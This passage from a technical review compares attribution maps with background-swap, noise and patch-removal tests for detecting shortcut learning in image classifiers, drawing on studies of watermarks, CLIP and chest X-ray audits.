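The AUC figures suggest that the networks trained without watermarks did respond to them. Their AUC was 0.898 on unmarked pictures, 0.871 when half of each class had a watermark and 0.847 when most marked pictures were dogs. If the watermark had only blurred the picture, the last two figures would have little reason to differ. A watermark that pushed the output towards "cat" would explain the gap, since it would make many dogs look more like cats to the network. High attribution to an unfamiliar watermark may then correctly reflect its effect on the network's output.

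This defence works less well for networks trained with uninformative watermarks. Their AUC was almost the same whether the watermark was mostly on dogs or equally common in both classes, so the watermark did not shift their predictions consistently towards either class. Yet their score for marked cats was 1.70.

Taking absolute values could account for part of this. Suppose four watermark pixels contribute 2, 2, 1 and −1 to the dog logit in one network, and 2, 1, −1 and −2 in another. The watermark adds 4 to the logit in the first network and nothing in the second, but the absolute attributions sum to 6 in both. Networks that have learned to cancel the watermark might look like the second case. Because Clark and colleagues removed the signs from every map, we can't tell from their scores whether signed sums would have separated the groups better.

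There are also good reasons to use absolute values. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues point out in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* that pixels on the object can receive negative attributions because they are stronger evidence for another class. In one test, they removed the pixels with the highest signed attributions and retrained the network. Accuracy stayed unexpectedly high because the remaining negative pixels still contained much of the object. When they removed pixels by absolute size instead, accuracy after retraining fell to its lowest level, 6% below that for random removal. Absolute values are therefore suitable for finding pixels that affect the decision, but they can't show the direction in which a watermark moves it.

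The study is also limited because it tested only one network design and used default settings. Captum's default of five draws makes Gradient-SHAP noisy, but this probably mattered little, because Integrated Gradients gave almost the same scores. For marked cats after training with the informative watermark, Integrated Gradients gave 1.89 and Gradient-SHAP gave 1.87. Clark and colleagues also acknowledge that learned information and novelty have some effect. No reply to the study seems to have been published so far.

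### Inverted colours and changes in lightness

Clark and colleagues also reversed the brightness encoding, so that 0 stood for the brightest value and 1 for the darkest. The pictures stayed the same, and newly trained networks performed as before. Those trained with the informative watermark reached an AUC of 0.922 on similar data and 0.782 when the watermark was uninformative, so they had learned the shortcut as well as the earlier networks had. But in all three groups of networks, adding the watermark now lowered the Gradient-SHAP score for the watermarked area instead of raising it.

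Clark and colleagues interpret this as sensitivity to the raw pixel values. The choice of baseline explains the reversal. As in the experiment by Kindermans and colleagues, an all-zero baseline is black in one encoding and white in the other, so a pale watermark is far from the first baseline and close to the second. The score is still misleading, because an auditor who left the baseline at zero would have found the shortcut less conspicuous in marked images than in unmarked ones.

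Deconvolution and one version of layer-wise relevance propagation did not reverse and still gave the area more attribution when it had a watermark. These methods seem to respond more to edges, which look the same in both encodings.

The paper's second study changed the lightness of the whole picture. Clark and colleagues took 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles and stored each as three channels: hue, lightness and saturation. In the version with a shortcut, they darkened half of the animal pictures and lightened half of the vehicle pictures. Networks trained on this version reached an AUC of 0.968 on similar pictures but only 0.643 when lightness no longer predicted the class.

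Darkness and brightness were equally useful to these networks, since one indicated animals and the other vehicles. A score that reflects what a network uses should therefore attribute more to the lightness channel for both dark and bright pictures. Gradient-SHAP attributed more to it for bright pictures and less for dark ones, and did the same for networks trained with uninformative changes in lightness or no changes. Only deconvolution showed the expected pattern. It attributed slightly more to lightness for both dark and bright pictures after training with the shortcut, and showed no clear effect after training without it.

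### The horse photographs

These results cast doubt on a well-known success of attribution maps. In Pascal VOC 2007, about a fifth of the horse photographs have a source tag, a line of text naming where the picture came from. Lapuschkin and colleagues reported in 2019 that maps from layer-wise relevance propagation had revealed that a Fisher vector model, an older type of classifier, recognised horses by this tag. The map for their neural network highlighted the horse and rider.

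Clark and colleagues object that a tag or watermark might attract high attribution because it stands out, even if the classifier has not learned to link it to horses. They tested the propagation rule that Lapuschkin and colleagues had used for neural networks. In watermarked images of cats, the relative importance of the watermarked area was 2.11 when the watermark had been informative in training, 1.77 when it had been uninformative and 3.18 when it had been absent. High attribution to a tag is therefore weak evidence that the classifier learned a shortcut.

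The 2019 conclusion rested on edited photographs as well as the map. When Lapuschkin and colleagues cut the tag out of horse photographs, the Fisher vector model's score for "horse" fell considerably, while the neural network's score barely changed. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector model changed its answer from "car" to "horse". These edits show that the Fisher vector model used the tag, regardless of what caused the bright patch in the map.

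The neural network's map did not concentrate on the same tag, which also counts against a pure salience explanation. The comparison is imperfect because the two models needed different propagation rules, and Clark and colleagues tested neither Fisher vectors nor this network.

A second finding from 2019 fits the salience explanation even less well. Lapuschkin and colleagues used a program to group similar maps and found that their neural network recognised some aeroplanes by the padding added at the edges to make the picture square. In aeroplane photographs this padding was mostly plain blue, with hardly any structure. Changing the type of padding strongly affected the network's output, so the maps had led to a real shortcut that was not conspicuous.

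### Scores relative to a control network

Correlated backgrounds and informative watermarks both moved the scores in the expected direction in most comparisons, but only slightly. The researchers could detect these shifts because they compared each network with one of the same design trained without the cue, scoring both on the same images with the same settings. This comparison cancels anything that the image or the attribution method adds equally to both scores, which is not possible with a score for a single network.

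*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* includes this comparison in the audit. It looks for shortcuts linked to a known attribute, such as a patient's sex in chest X-rays, and uses three networks: the one under test, one trained on balanced data, and one trained to predict the attribute itself. A program divides each image into regions, ranks them by attribution, and compares the average ranks across the networks. This can point to regions that carry information about sex even if a radiologist would see nothing unusual there.

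To use the control networks, the auditor needs training data with the attribute recorded and has to train two more networks. Before interpreting a gap like the 0.17 between informative and uninformative watermarks, the auditor would also have to know how much the scores of identically trained networks differ.

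## Measuring reliance by changing the background

An intervention test directly measures how a network responds to a changed background, whereas comparing its score with a control network's shows only whether the score is unusual. The tester edits the image, runs the same network again and records the change in output or accuracy. The edit can replace the background, add noise to it or remove it piece by piece, and the result depends on which edit is used.

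### Swapping backgrounds between classes

The best-known swap test is the one that Xiao and colleagues introduced in 2020 with ImageNet-9, their nine-class collection of photographs. It has four steps:

1. Cut the object out of each photograph with GrabCut, a program that separates an object from its surroundings.
2. Make empty scenes by covering the objects in other photographs with copies of a strip of their own background.
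3. Paste each object onto a scene from its own class, and then onto a scene from a random class.
4. Run the network on both sets of pictures and subtract the accuracies:

background gap = accuracy on same-class scenes − accuracy on random scenes

A ResNet-50 trained on a large set of photographs from the nine classes reached 89.9% accuracy on same-class backgrounds and 75.6% on random ones, a gap of 14.3 points. A ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet reached 82.3% and 76.3%, a gap of 6.0 points. Xiao and colleagues could not fully explain the difference. Training with finer classes narrowed the gap by 2.3 points, and adding more images of the same classes barely changed it.

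The gap measures how much a network depends on the background, not how much it can learn from one. Of the five ImageNet-trained networks tested, the least accurate on ImageNet correctly classified 15.7% of images showing only the background and had a gap of 13.6 points. The most accurate classified more of them correctly, 20.6%, but had a smaller gap, 7.8 points.

Xiao and colleagues also sorted individual images by whether the network recognised the full photograph, the object on a random scene and the background alone. They concluded that a network trained on a smaller set of the nine classes needed the background for about 35% of the photographs, because it got the full photograph right but failed on the object in a random scene. This figure is probably too high. The same network's accuracy dropped from 86.0% to 73.8% when objects were moved to other scenes of their own class, so some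 of the failures come from the editing or from losing the original scene.

These results are dated because they describe older networks such as ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-B0, but background dependence has not disappeared. Bersch and colleagues measured losses of 9 to 19 points in 2026.

For a single image, the tester can record the change in the logit instead of accuracy. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, define the effect of a visual cue q as

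Δ_q(x) = S_c(x) − S_c(x without q)

where c is the class that the network predicts for the original image. For the cow whose logit fell from 9 on the pasture to 6 on the beach, the effect is 3. They also measured accuracy after removing the background from the Waterbirds test images, averaging over a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. Accuracy on the worst combination of bird and scene rose from 75.8% to 85.7%, but accuracy on birds in their usual scenes fell from 98.1% to 93.0%. The background had been helping the networks with one group and misleading them with the other, so an average over all images would have hidden much of its influence.

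### Adding equal noise to the object or the background

*A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, by Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), compares how much a network suffers when noise covers the object and when it covers the background. The study uses RIVAL10, a set of about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten classes with an outline of each object. With n for random noise, m for the mask and ⊙ for pixel-by-pixel multiplication, the two edited versions are

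noisy object = clip(x + n ⊙ m)

noisy background = clip(x + n ⊙ (1 − m))

The clip function keeps pixel values within the permitted range. Let a_fg be the accuracy with a noisy object, a_bg the accuracy with a noisy background and ā their average. The score, called relative foreground sensitivity, is

RFS = (a_bg − a_fg) / (2 min(ā, 1 − ā))

A positive score means that noise on the object lowers accuracy more than noise on the background. The denominator is the largest gap possible for the network's average accuracy. If a network scores 90% with a noisy background and 70% with a noisy object, the average is 80%, the gap can't exceed 40 points, and RFS is 0.5. A network with accuracies of 60% and 40% has the same 20-point gap, but its RFS is 0.2 because the gap could have been 100 points.

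Moayeri and colleagues added noise separately to the object and the background of every test photograph, using seven noise levels and ten random draws at each level, for a total of 140 noisy versions per photograph. All the networks were at least 90% accurate on clean images. ResNets with adversarial training, which makes a network resist tiny changes designed to fool it, had the lowest RFS. Networks trained to match different views of an image, or images with captions, also tended to have lower RFS than ordinary ones. Vision transformers, which divide the image into square patches, had lower RFS with patches of 32 by 32 pixels than with 16 by 16. For ships and birds, noise in the background often reduced accuracy more than noise on the object.

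Noise of equal strength per pixel adds up to a larger total disturbance in the larger region. Moayeri and colleagues therefore repeated the test with the same total disturbance in both regions and found nearly the same trends.

RFS compares the two regions, so it does not show how far accuracy fell. A network that loses no accuracy and one that loses 40 points whichever region is noisy both score about zero. Noise also adds texture to the image while hiding what was there. The added texture in the background may cause errors even if the network made little use of the original scene.

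### Removing patches from a vision transformer

A vision transformer turns each patch of the image into a list of numbers called a token and processes the tokens as a sequence. Because the sequence can have any length, a tester can leave a token out without putting anything in its place. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, used this to measure the effect of each patch. Their networks divide the image into 196 patches. If ŷ is the probability of the correct class for the full image and ŷ_−k the probability without token k, the token's influence is

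Δ_k = ŷ − ŷ_−k

Repeating this for every patch takes 196 additional runs per image. Kang and colleagues then compare the patches outside the object's box with those inside it:

average ratio = mean Δ_k outside / mean Δ_k inside

maximum ratio = highest Δ_k outside / highest Δ_k inside

Three transformers with the same design were trained in different ways. One learned from labelled images, one by matching its own outputs for different views of an image (DINO), and one by filling in missing parts of images (MAE). On the 26,317 photographs that all three classified correctly, the average ratio was 0.54 for the model trained on labels, 0.33 for DINO and 0.61 for MAE. For DINO, removing a patch outside the box therefore had about a third of the effect of removing one inside it. The ratio varied considerably with the training method.

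Kang and colleagues prefer the maximum ratio because it picks up small but influential cues such as watermarks. However, it also depends on the object's size. If the influences were random and the object covered 20 of the 196 patches, the highest value would fall outside the object 90% of the time. This may be why the first network's maximum ratio fell from 0.88 for the smallest objects to 0.51 for the largest, while its average ratio rose from 0.37 to 0.64.

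The ratio also depends on what the box includes. Among correctly classified photographs, ImageNet's "space bar" class had the highest maximum ratio of any class for the first network, at 4.99. A network can hardly identify a space bar without the rest of the keyboard, most of which lies outside the box. Pucks and ping-pong balls also had high ratios, because they can be as small as one patch and the players around them indicate the sport.

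Removing one patch at a time can miss a classifier's reliance on a background that fills many patches. If any one of 50 grass patches is enough to support "cow", removing a single patch changes nothing, so every grass patch gets an influence of zero. In the first network, removing the most influential patch lowered the probability of the correct class by 0.06 on average, while removing the top 20 together lowered it by 0.20.

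### Masking groups of patches in CLIP

Removing similar patches together reduces this problem. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, in *Concept Regions Matter*, do this for CLIP, a family of networks trained to match images with captions. CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with a text for each class and choosing the most similar one. The method works as follows:

1. Sort the image's patches into K groups by the similarity of their internal representations, so that the water might form one group and the bird another. Their example images use seven groups.
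2. For one group at a time, stop the network from drawing on its patches in any layer.
3. Record the drop in similarity to the text, Δs_k = s − s_k, where s is the original similarity and s_k the similarity without group k.
4. Divide each drop by the sum of all drops, w_k = Δs_k / Σ Δs_j, and give this value to every patch in the group.

The result is a map built from interventions, which Agarwal and colleagues compared with object and background masks to decide whether each wrong prediction came mainly from the object or the background.

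They applied this to CounterAnimals, a benchmark that divides animal photographs into an easy and a hard set according to CLIP's accuracy. The hard set is meant to contain unusual backgrounds. CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the easy set and 46.6% of the hard set, but the background accounted for a similar proportion of the errors in each, 6.2% and 7.3%. Confusion between similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah, was much more common. A drop in accuracy between two sets of photographs therefore may not come from the background, because the animals' poses and sizes can also differ.

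To control these differences, Agarwal and colleagues used an image-editing model to make 33,000 pictures of objects from 33 classes in 20 kinds of surroundings. On average, CLIP's accuracy was 23.8 points lower on these pictures than on the original photographs. The drop was close to zero for some classes and more than 50 points for others. The background now accounted for 15.6% of the errors. Unlike the swap test of Xiao and colleagues, this comparison has no edited pictures with matching backgrounds, so the 23.8 points include any accuracy lost because of the editing itself.

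Changing the object's scale roughly doubled the proportion of errors from the background for most of the 18 versions of CLIP they tested, which they interpret as greater reliance on background cues. If the objects became smaller, part of the increase could be due to chance, because a map unrelated to the object would then overlap more with the background. After the change in scale, the background accounted for 50.7% of the errors of a network with 32-pixel patches and 30.5% of those of a similar network with 16-pixel patches. This comparison is less open to the objection because both networks were tested on the same pictures. Moayeri and colleagues had found a difference in the same direction using noise.

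### Attribution and intervention on the same networks

Moayeri and colleagues also computed Grad-CAM maps for the networks in their RIVAL10 noise test, which allows one of the clearest comparisons between the noise test and attribution maps. They marked the pixels with at least half the map's maximum value and measured how much these overlapped the object. The average overlap was similar for networks with very different RFS. Four other measures, including the share of the map's total value that fell on the object, did not consistently distinguish the networks either.

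The conflict is clearest for the adversarially trained ResNets. They had the lowest RFS in the noise test and were among the networks that lost the most accuracy when Moayeri and colleagues turned the backgrounds grey. Both results contradict their Grad-CAM maps, which matched the objects well and which an auditor would take as a sign of low background reliance. CLIP's transformers scored low on both the maps and the noise test, so the results don't always conflict.

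For each image, Kang and colleagues replaced the token influences with Grad-CAM or attention values and computed the same ratios. They then correlated these with the original ratios. Attention values are the weights a transformer uses to combine information from different patches. The table gives the correlations for correctly classified images.

| Map and ratio | Trained on labels | DINO | MAE |
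|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, average ratio | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Grad-CAM, maximum ratio | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Attention, average ratio | 0.23 | 0.81 | 0.33 |
| Attention, maximum ratio | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.29 |

Ranking images by Grad-CAM's average ratio would give an order almost unrelated to the one from token removal. This doesn't prove that Grad-CAM is wrong, because a few extreme ratios can distort such correlations and different interventions also give different results. Kang and colleagues added noise inside and outside the relevant region of 4,375 images and checked whether this gave the same answer as token removal about which side mattered more. The answers matched for 59.5% to 79.5% of the images, depending on the network and the ratio. If each method independently found the object more important in 75% of images, they would match on 62.5% by chance.

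Wang and Lu's results suggest why Grad-CAM could go wrong. They replaced the network's internal values at the background's location with values from a run without that background, one layer at a time. In the early layers, this reversed most of the background's effect on the output. On Waterbirds, it typically stopped doing so about 60% of the way through the network, because information about the background had spread to other locations. Grad-CAM reads its map from a late layer, where a value at the bird's location may already depend on the water around it. Gradient-SHAP avoids this problem because it follows the gradient back to the input pixels.

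The evidence on Integrated Gradients is less direct, because it comes from a test on parts of the object rather than the background. *FunnyBirds* (2023) introduced computer-generated birds with separate parts, such as a beak and wings, so that a tester can remove one part and record the change in output. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) reports how well several methods rank the parts by this change. The score is a rank correlation rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so 0.5 means no relation. Integrated Gradients scored 0.59 for a ResNet-50, 0.65 for a vision transformer and 0.67 for VGG16, an older convolutional network. These scores correspond to correlations of only 0.18 to 0.34. A sum over the whole background could do better or worse.

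*GANMEX* (2020) comes closer to Gradient-SHAP because it includes expected gradients, the quantity that Gradient-SHAP estimates. It reports that both expected gradients and Integrated Gradients put too much attribution on the object even when the background scene distinguished the classes, so a background score from these maps would have been too low. But the paper judged the maps by which part of the picture differed between the classes rather than by a measured loss of output.

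In two experiments described in the previous section, the attribution changed much less than the network's behaviour did. Yang and Kim compared Integrated Gradients with the effect of removing pasted objects, and Clark and colleagues compared Gradient-SHAP with the effect of making a watermark uninformative. No study found so far compares Gradient-SHAP background scores with background swaps on the same networks, so it is unknown how well the two would agree on ordinary photographs.

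### How edited images can mislead

The main objection to interventions is that the edited image may be unlike anything the network saw in training. Convolutional networks can't skip a missing region, so the tester has to fill it, and the network may respond to the filling. Kang and colleagues show examples in which a ResNet-50 recognised the full photographs but mistook a partly blacked-out panda for a soccer ball and a partly blacked-out corgi for a doormat. Vision transformers still recognised the animals when the masked patches were left out of the sequence. These examples were hand-picked, so they show that the problem exists but not how common it is. Removing a whole background would also leave the transformer with far fewer tokens than it usually receives, which is a much larger change than removing one token of 196.

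What replaces the background also affects the result. The table shows how two ResNet-50 networks from Xiao and colleagues' study performed on the same kinds of objects with different backgrounds. The second network was trained on about four times as many images as the first.

| Background | Smaller training set | Larger training set |
|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | 86.0% | 96.3% |
| Another scene from the same class | 73.8% | 89.9% |
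| Black | 63.2% | 84.1% |
| Scene from a random class | 53.6% | 75.6% |
| Scene from the next class on the list | 48.8% | 71.2% |

Compared with its result on the original photographs, the second network loses 12 points with a black background, 21 with a random scene and 25 with a scene from one particular wrong class. A black background removes the helpful scene, while a scene from another class also adds evidence for a wrong answer. The same-class scenes control for rough edges and traces of the old background around the object.

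*How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) found that a diffusion classifier's accuracy also depends on what replaces the background. This type of classifier uses an image-generating model to find the class that best fits a picture. Its accuracy was 91.4% on the original images, 97.0% with backgrounds based on the class name, 81.3% without a background and 72.4% with textured backgrounds. A version of CLIP reached 97.1% without a background, about the same as on the original images. Reporting only one of these conditions would hide how much the diffusion classifier's accuracy varies.

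Removing the object to test the background alone causes a different problem, because the hole can keep the object's shape. When Xiao and colleagues blacked out the exact outline of the object, the network with the larger training set still recognised 55.8% of the images. When they blacked out the whole box around it, accuracy fell to 34.0%. Even a box leaves some information about the object, because its size is related to the class. A network trained only on objects against black, never on real backgrounds, scored about 23% on images with the object's box removed or covered, compared with 11% for guessing.

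Filling the hole with a realistic scene can make the measurement worse, because the fill may bring back the removed object. Xiao and colleagues therefore avoided neural networks that fill in missing areas. Such a network may have learned that a gap on a flower usually contains an insect, and paint the insect back in.

### Weighing the two approaches

Attribution leaves the photograph unedited but still involves unnatural images. Gradient-SHAP computes gradients at blends of the photograph and a baseline, and an even blend of a cow and a city street is also unlike the training data. Changing the background, however, measures the network's actual output for an image that the tester can inspect. The tester can trace a strange result to a poor cut-out or a distracting fill, whereas an error in an attribution map is hard to detect without a separate test.

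Attribution can take more computation than swapping the background. Both approaches need a mask to separate the object from the background. Given a clean cut-out and a new scene, a swap takes one additional run of the network, while Gradient-SHAP takes 200 gradient computations with SHAP's default settings. Most of the work in a swap is preparing the pictures, and Xiao and colleagues had to remove bad cut-outs from their test set by hand. Attribution avoids this work and can use a rough box as the mask, although the box then affects the score.

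The methods also measure different things, so their results can differ even when every calculation is correct.

| Method | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Background gap | Loss of accuracy when the background stops matching the label |
| Change in logit | Effect of replacing one background with another in one image |
| Relative foreground sensitivity | Whether noise does more damage on the object or in the background |
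| Token removal | Effect of one patch while all the others remain |
| Patch-group masking | Effect of a group of similar patches on the match with a class name |
| Gradient-SHAP background share | Part of the attribution, counted from the baseline set, that lies in the background |

Only the first two directly measure the changes in accuracy and output that people usually mean by background reliance. The background gap is the most relevant for a classifier that will work in new surroundings, provided the test scenes resemble those surroundings. If the auditor doesn't know which part of the background to change, they can use an attribution map to find a candidate, such as the padding in the aeroplane photographs, and then edit that part to test whether the classifier relies on it.

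## What an audit based on attribution maps can miss

*Explainable AI for chest radiographs* (Haupt, Jolkver and Schwerk, July 2026) audited a pneumonia classifier to find out why it made more mistakes on women than on men. The audit used attribution maps to look for a possible shortcut, but did not edit any images to test it.

### Pneumonia maps for men and women

The classifier averaged the predictions of five training runs of the same convolutional network. The test set contained 1,000 X-rays, with 250 pneumonia cases and 250 other images for each sex. The AUC was 0.882 for men and 0.837 for women. Among patients without pneumonia, the classifier gave false alarms for 73 women and 55 men.

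Two pretrained networks outlined the lungs, which were the target region, and a physician inspected the outlines. Haupt and colleagues averaged the five networks' Grad-CAM maps for each image and computed the share of the averaged map inside the lungs. This share was 64.7% for men and 60.8% for women, a difference of 3.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 6.4). It was lowest for false alarms, at 48.9% for men and 42.0% for women, but the confidence interval for that difference between men and women includes zero.

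Haupt and colleagues warn that 64.7% does not measure how much of the decision was based on the lungs, because Grad-CAM maps are coarse and often extend onto the ribs and image edges. They treat the difference between the sexes as a hypothesis. Breast shadows, soft tissue or body shape may have contributed to the errors, but confirming this would require experiments such as masking those areas.

The gap may also reflect how much of the image the lungs fill, which the comparison does not adjust for. If they filled 35% of the image in men and 32% in women, an evenly spread map would produce a gap of 3 points. Women also have more false alarms, and these images have the lowest shares. If women had the same mix of correct and incorrect predictions as men, the gap would shrink by about one point.

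Haupt and colleagues got a more direct clue by retraining the network with a penalty for encoding the patient's sex. The gap in AUC fell from 0.045 to 0.003, but the confidence interval for the new gap, −0.044 to 0.049, still includes the original gap.

### Shortcuts that leave the score unchanged

The lung score only covers shortcuts outside the lungs. Chest drains, tubes that remove air or fluid, are a known shortcut in X-ray classifiers, and a drain can lie across the lung. Suppose signs of disease in the lungs add 2 logits to the output and the drain adds 3. The background share is 60% if the drain lies outside the lung mask and 0% if it lies inside, although the classifier relies on the drain equally in both cases. The network that told stars from moons by their position could also get a perfect score if all its attribution fell on the objects.

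Other cues cover the whole image, such as a colour cast from a particular camera. Let g be the fraction of attribution that comes from such a cue, and suppose it is spread evenly while the rest lies on the object. If the object fills a fraction a of the image, then

background share = g × (1 − a)

With g = 0.5 and a = 0.3, the background's share is 35%, half the chance level of 70%. An auditor might conclude that the classifier concentrates on the object, although half of the attribution comes from the colour cast. If the classifier used only the colour cast, the share would be 70%, the same as for a map of pure noise.

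A cue can also cause an error by being absent. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* trained a network to tell sheep from cows, with a red square in the corner of the training pictures of sheep. The network often mistook sheep without the square for cows. For one of these errors, the Grad-CAM map mainly highlighted the sheep. The red square appeared only when the researchers traced the prediction back to the training images that had influenced it most.

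Gradient-SHAP could reveal a cue that is missing from a picture if the baseline set contains that cue. Suppose the square adds 4 to the "sheep" logit, independently of everything else, and appears in half of the baselines. The corner of a picture without the square would then get an extra attribution of −2 for "sheep". A black baseline would not show this, and a share computed only from positive attributions would discard any resulting negative values.

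### Known and unknown shortcuts

Auditors often don't know which shortcut to look for. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations can still reveal the shortcut in that case. They used hand X-rays for estimating bone age, knee X-rays for grading arthritis, and photographs of dog breeds. They added an artificial shortcut (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes, or a blurred background) to the training images of a single class.

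To check whether a network had learned a shortcut, they added the shortcut to images that the network had assigned to other classes and counted how often the prediction changed to the class linked to the shortcut. A network counted as a shortcut network if this happened more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it happened less than 10% of the time for every shortcut and class.

The study made attribution maps with the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation. It compared maps using structural similarity, a measure of how alike two pictures look. Values of 0.2 to 0.4 indicate weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate similarity, and above 0.75 high similarity. The ideal map for a shortcut network highlights only the shortcut.

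The table gives the results for Integrated Gradients with the hospital tag.

| Measure | Maps compared | Bone age | Knee | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known-shortcut detection | Shortcut network on tagged images, and the ideal map | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Cause for concern | Shortcut and normal networks on untagged images | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| False alarm | Shortcut and normal networks on tagged images | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.68 |
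| False alarm against the ideal map | Normal network on tagged images, and the ideal map | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.77 |

A high value in the first row is good, because it means the map shows the tag that the network uses. High values in the other rows are bad. In the second row, they would mean that both networks produce almost the same maps for untagged images, so an auditor who sees only those images gets no warning. In the last two rows, they would mean that a normal network's map makes it look as if the network uses the tag.

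The dog results show how serious false alarms can be. The normal network's maps resembled the ideal shortcut map almost as closely as the shortcut network's did (0.77 versus 0.79). The watermark study found the same problem with Gradient-SHAP. The same partial defence applies, because the tag may have moved the normal networks' logits while rarely changing their predictions.

Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the second row that the maps do not reveal an unknown tag. The numbers support this less clearly, because a similarity of 0.35 is weak, which means the maps of the two networks did differ. But the maps of any two separately trained networks can differ, and an auditor usually has no normal network for comparison. The similarity between two normal networks would have been a useful reference. For the blurred background, none of the methods reliably showed the shortcut, even when it was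 known and present in the image.

The study also tested whether people could use the explanations. Its 200 participants rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine learning model. Some were told about possible shortcuts, and the others, the blinded group, were not. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, scores for named concepts (TCAV), the most influential training images, or only the predictions. The table gives the median ratings.

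| Explanation | Normal, blinded | Normal, told | Shortcut, blinded | Shortcut, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only participants who knew about possible shortcuts and had concept scores rejected the shortcut network. SmoothGrad helped somewhat, since blinded participants rated the shortcut network one point lower than the normal one. But their median rating of the shortcut network was still 3, which is neutral, and telling participants about shortcuts did not lower it.

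A program can use a background score to flag a tag next to the hand even if nobody has noticed the tag, because anything outside the hand counts as background. The tag still has to appear in the audited images, and the map has to be computed for the class linked to the tag. Even then, a high score doesn't necessarily mean that the classifier relies on the background.

### Comparing the rankings of three networks

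Comparing the tested network with control networks can reduce false alarms. The OSCAR method, introduced in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* in December 2025, uses the two controls described earlier: the balanced network and the attribute network, which predicts a trait such as the patient's sex.

1. Compute attribution maps for all three networks on the same test images.
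2. Divide each image into regions, such as the squares of a grid, and average the attribution in each.
3. Rank the regions within each image, then take each region's median rank over all images. This gives one ranking per network.
4. Calculate how closely the tested network's ranking matches the attribute network's, after removing what the balanced network's ranking explains.

The last step is a partial correlation. If r is the ordinary correlation between two rankings, it equals

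[r(test, attribute) − r(test, balanced) × r(attribute, balanced)] / √{[1 − r(test, balanced)²] × [1 − r(attribute, balanced)²]}

Suppose the balanced network's ranking correlates at 0.6 with the tested network's and at 0.5 with the attribute network's. If the tested and attribute rankings correlate at 0.8, their partial correlation is 0.72. If they correlate at only 0.3, the partial correlation is 0, because the balanced network's ranking accounts for all of the similarity.

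The experiments paired hair colour with gender in face photographs, fluid around the lungs with sex in chest X-rays, and Alzheimer's disease with sex in brain scans. For faces and X-rays, the label matched the attribute in all but 50 of the tested network's 10,000 training images. With Grad-CAM maps, the partial correlations were 0.85 to 0.97 for faces, 0.76 to 0.92 for X-rays and 0.89 for brain scans.

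As the researchers added more exceptions to the training data, accuracy on the worst group rose and the partial correlation fell. When exceptions were 40% of the data, the partial correlation was negative for faces and near zero for X-rays. The ordinary correlation between the tested and attribute networks hardly changed for X-rays, so the balanced network was needed in that case.

OSCAR also distinguishes using an attribute from only encoding it. A simple classifier could predict sex from the internal values of the biased X-ray network with an AUC of 0.924, and from those of the balanced network with an AUC of 0.909. Both networks encoded sex, but the biased one had much lower worst-group performance.

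The researchers then used the regions OSCAR identified to change how the networks combine information from different parts of the image. For a ResNet-50 trained on faces, accuracy on the worst group rose from 20.8% to 74.8%. When the same adjustments were shifted to other places, that accuracy averaged 21.1%, so the gain depended on the location. For X-rays, accuracy rose from 25.9% to 30.3% in one network and fell from 34.6% to 33.4% in another. The cue may be too spread out in X-rays for this kind of correction.

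OSCAR needs no masks, but the training data must contain enough exceptions to build a balanced set. It also assumes that the images are roughly aligned, so that the same region shows the same part of a face or body. It can only find shortcuts linked to the chosen attribute. If that attribute is sex, and the tested and balanced networks both rely on a hospital tag unrelated to it, the partial correlation removes what they share, and OSCAR may miss the tag.

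Its significance test also probably produces p-values that are too small. The test shuffles the regions randomly, as if their ranks were unrelated, but neighbouring regions tend to have similar values, especially in Grad-CAM maps.

### Different shortcuts in different images

A single ranking for the whole dataset can hide a shortcut that affects only some images. In *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) therefore calculated the partial correlation for each image separately and called it shortcut alignment. They also calculated task alignment, which measures how closely the tested network's ranking matches the balanced network's after removing what the attribute network explains.

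A program sorted each region's contributions to the two scores into eight recurring patterns, called shortcut groups, and measured how strongly each image showed each pattern. In one group of face pictures, the ten most typical images were mostly of blond people and mostly of men. Blond men were rare in the training data, and the network misclassified nine of the ten images.

To test whether the groups help auditors find errors, the researchers fitted them on half of the test images and calculated an error rate for each group. They used these rates to rank the other half by risk. Across five datasets and two types of network, the 20% of images ranked riskiest contained between 32% and 74% of the errors, compared with about 20% for a random selection of the same size.

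Task alignment contributed much more to this result than shortcut alignment did. Ranking images by shortcut alignment alone found 17% to 37% of the errors. Ranking them by low task alignment found 35% to 80%, more than the shortcut groups did in nine of the ten combinations of dataset and network. An unusual difference from the balanced network was therefore a better sign of an error than similarity to the attribute network.

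This may be because each map explains the class that its own network predicts. When the tested network is wrong and the balanced one is right, their maps explain different classes, which could by itself lower task alignment. An auditor who has the balanced network could also flag every image on which the two predictions differ, without computing any maps. The comparison with other rankings does not include this rule, so it's unclear how much the maps add for finding errors, though they do show where in an image to look.

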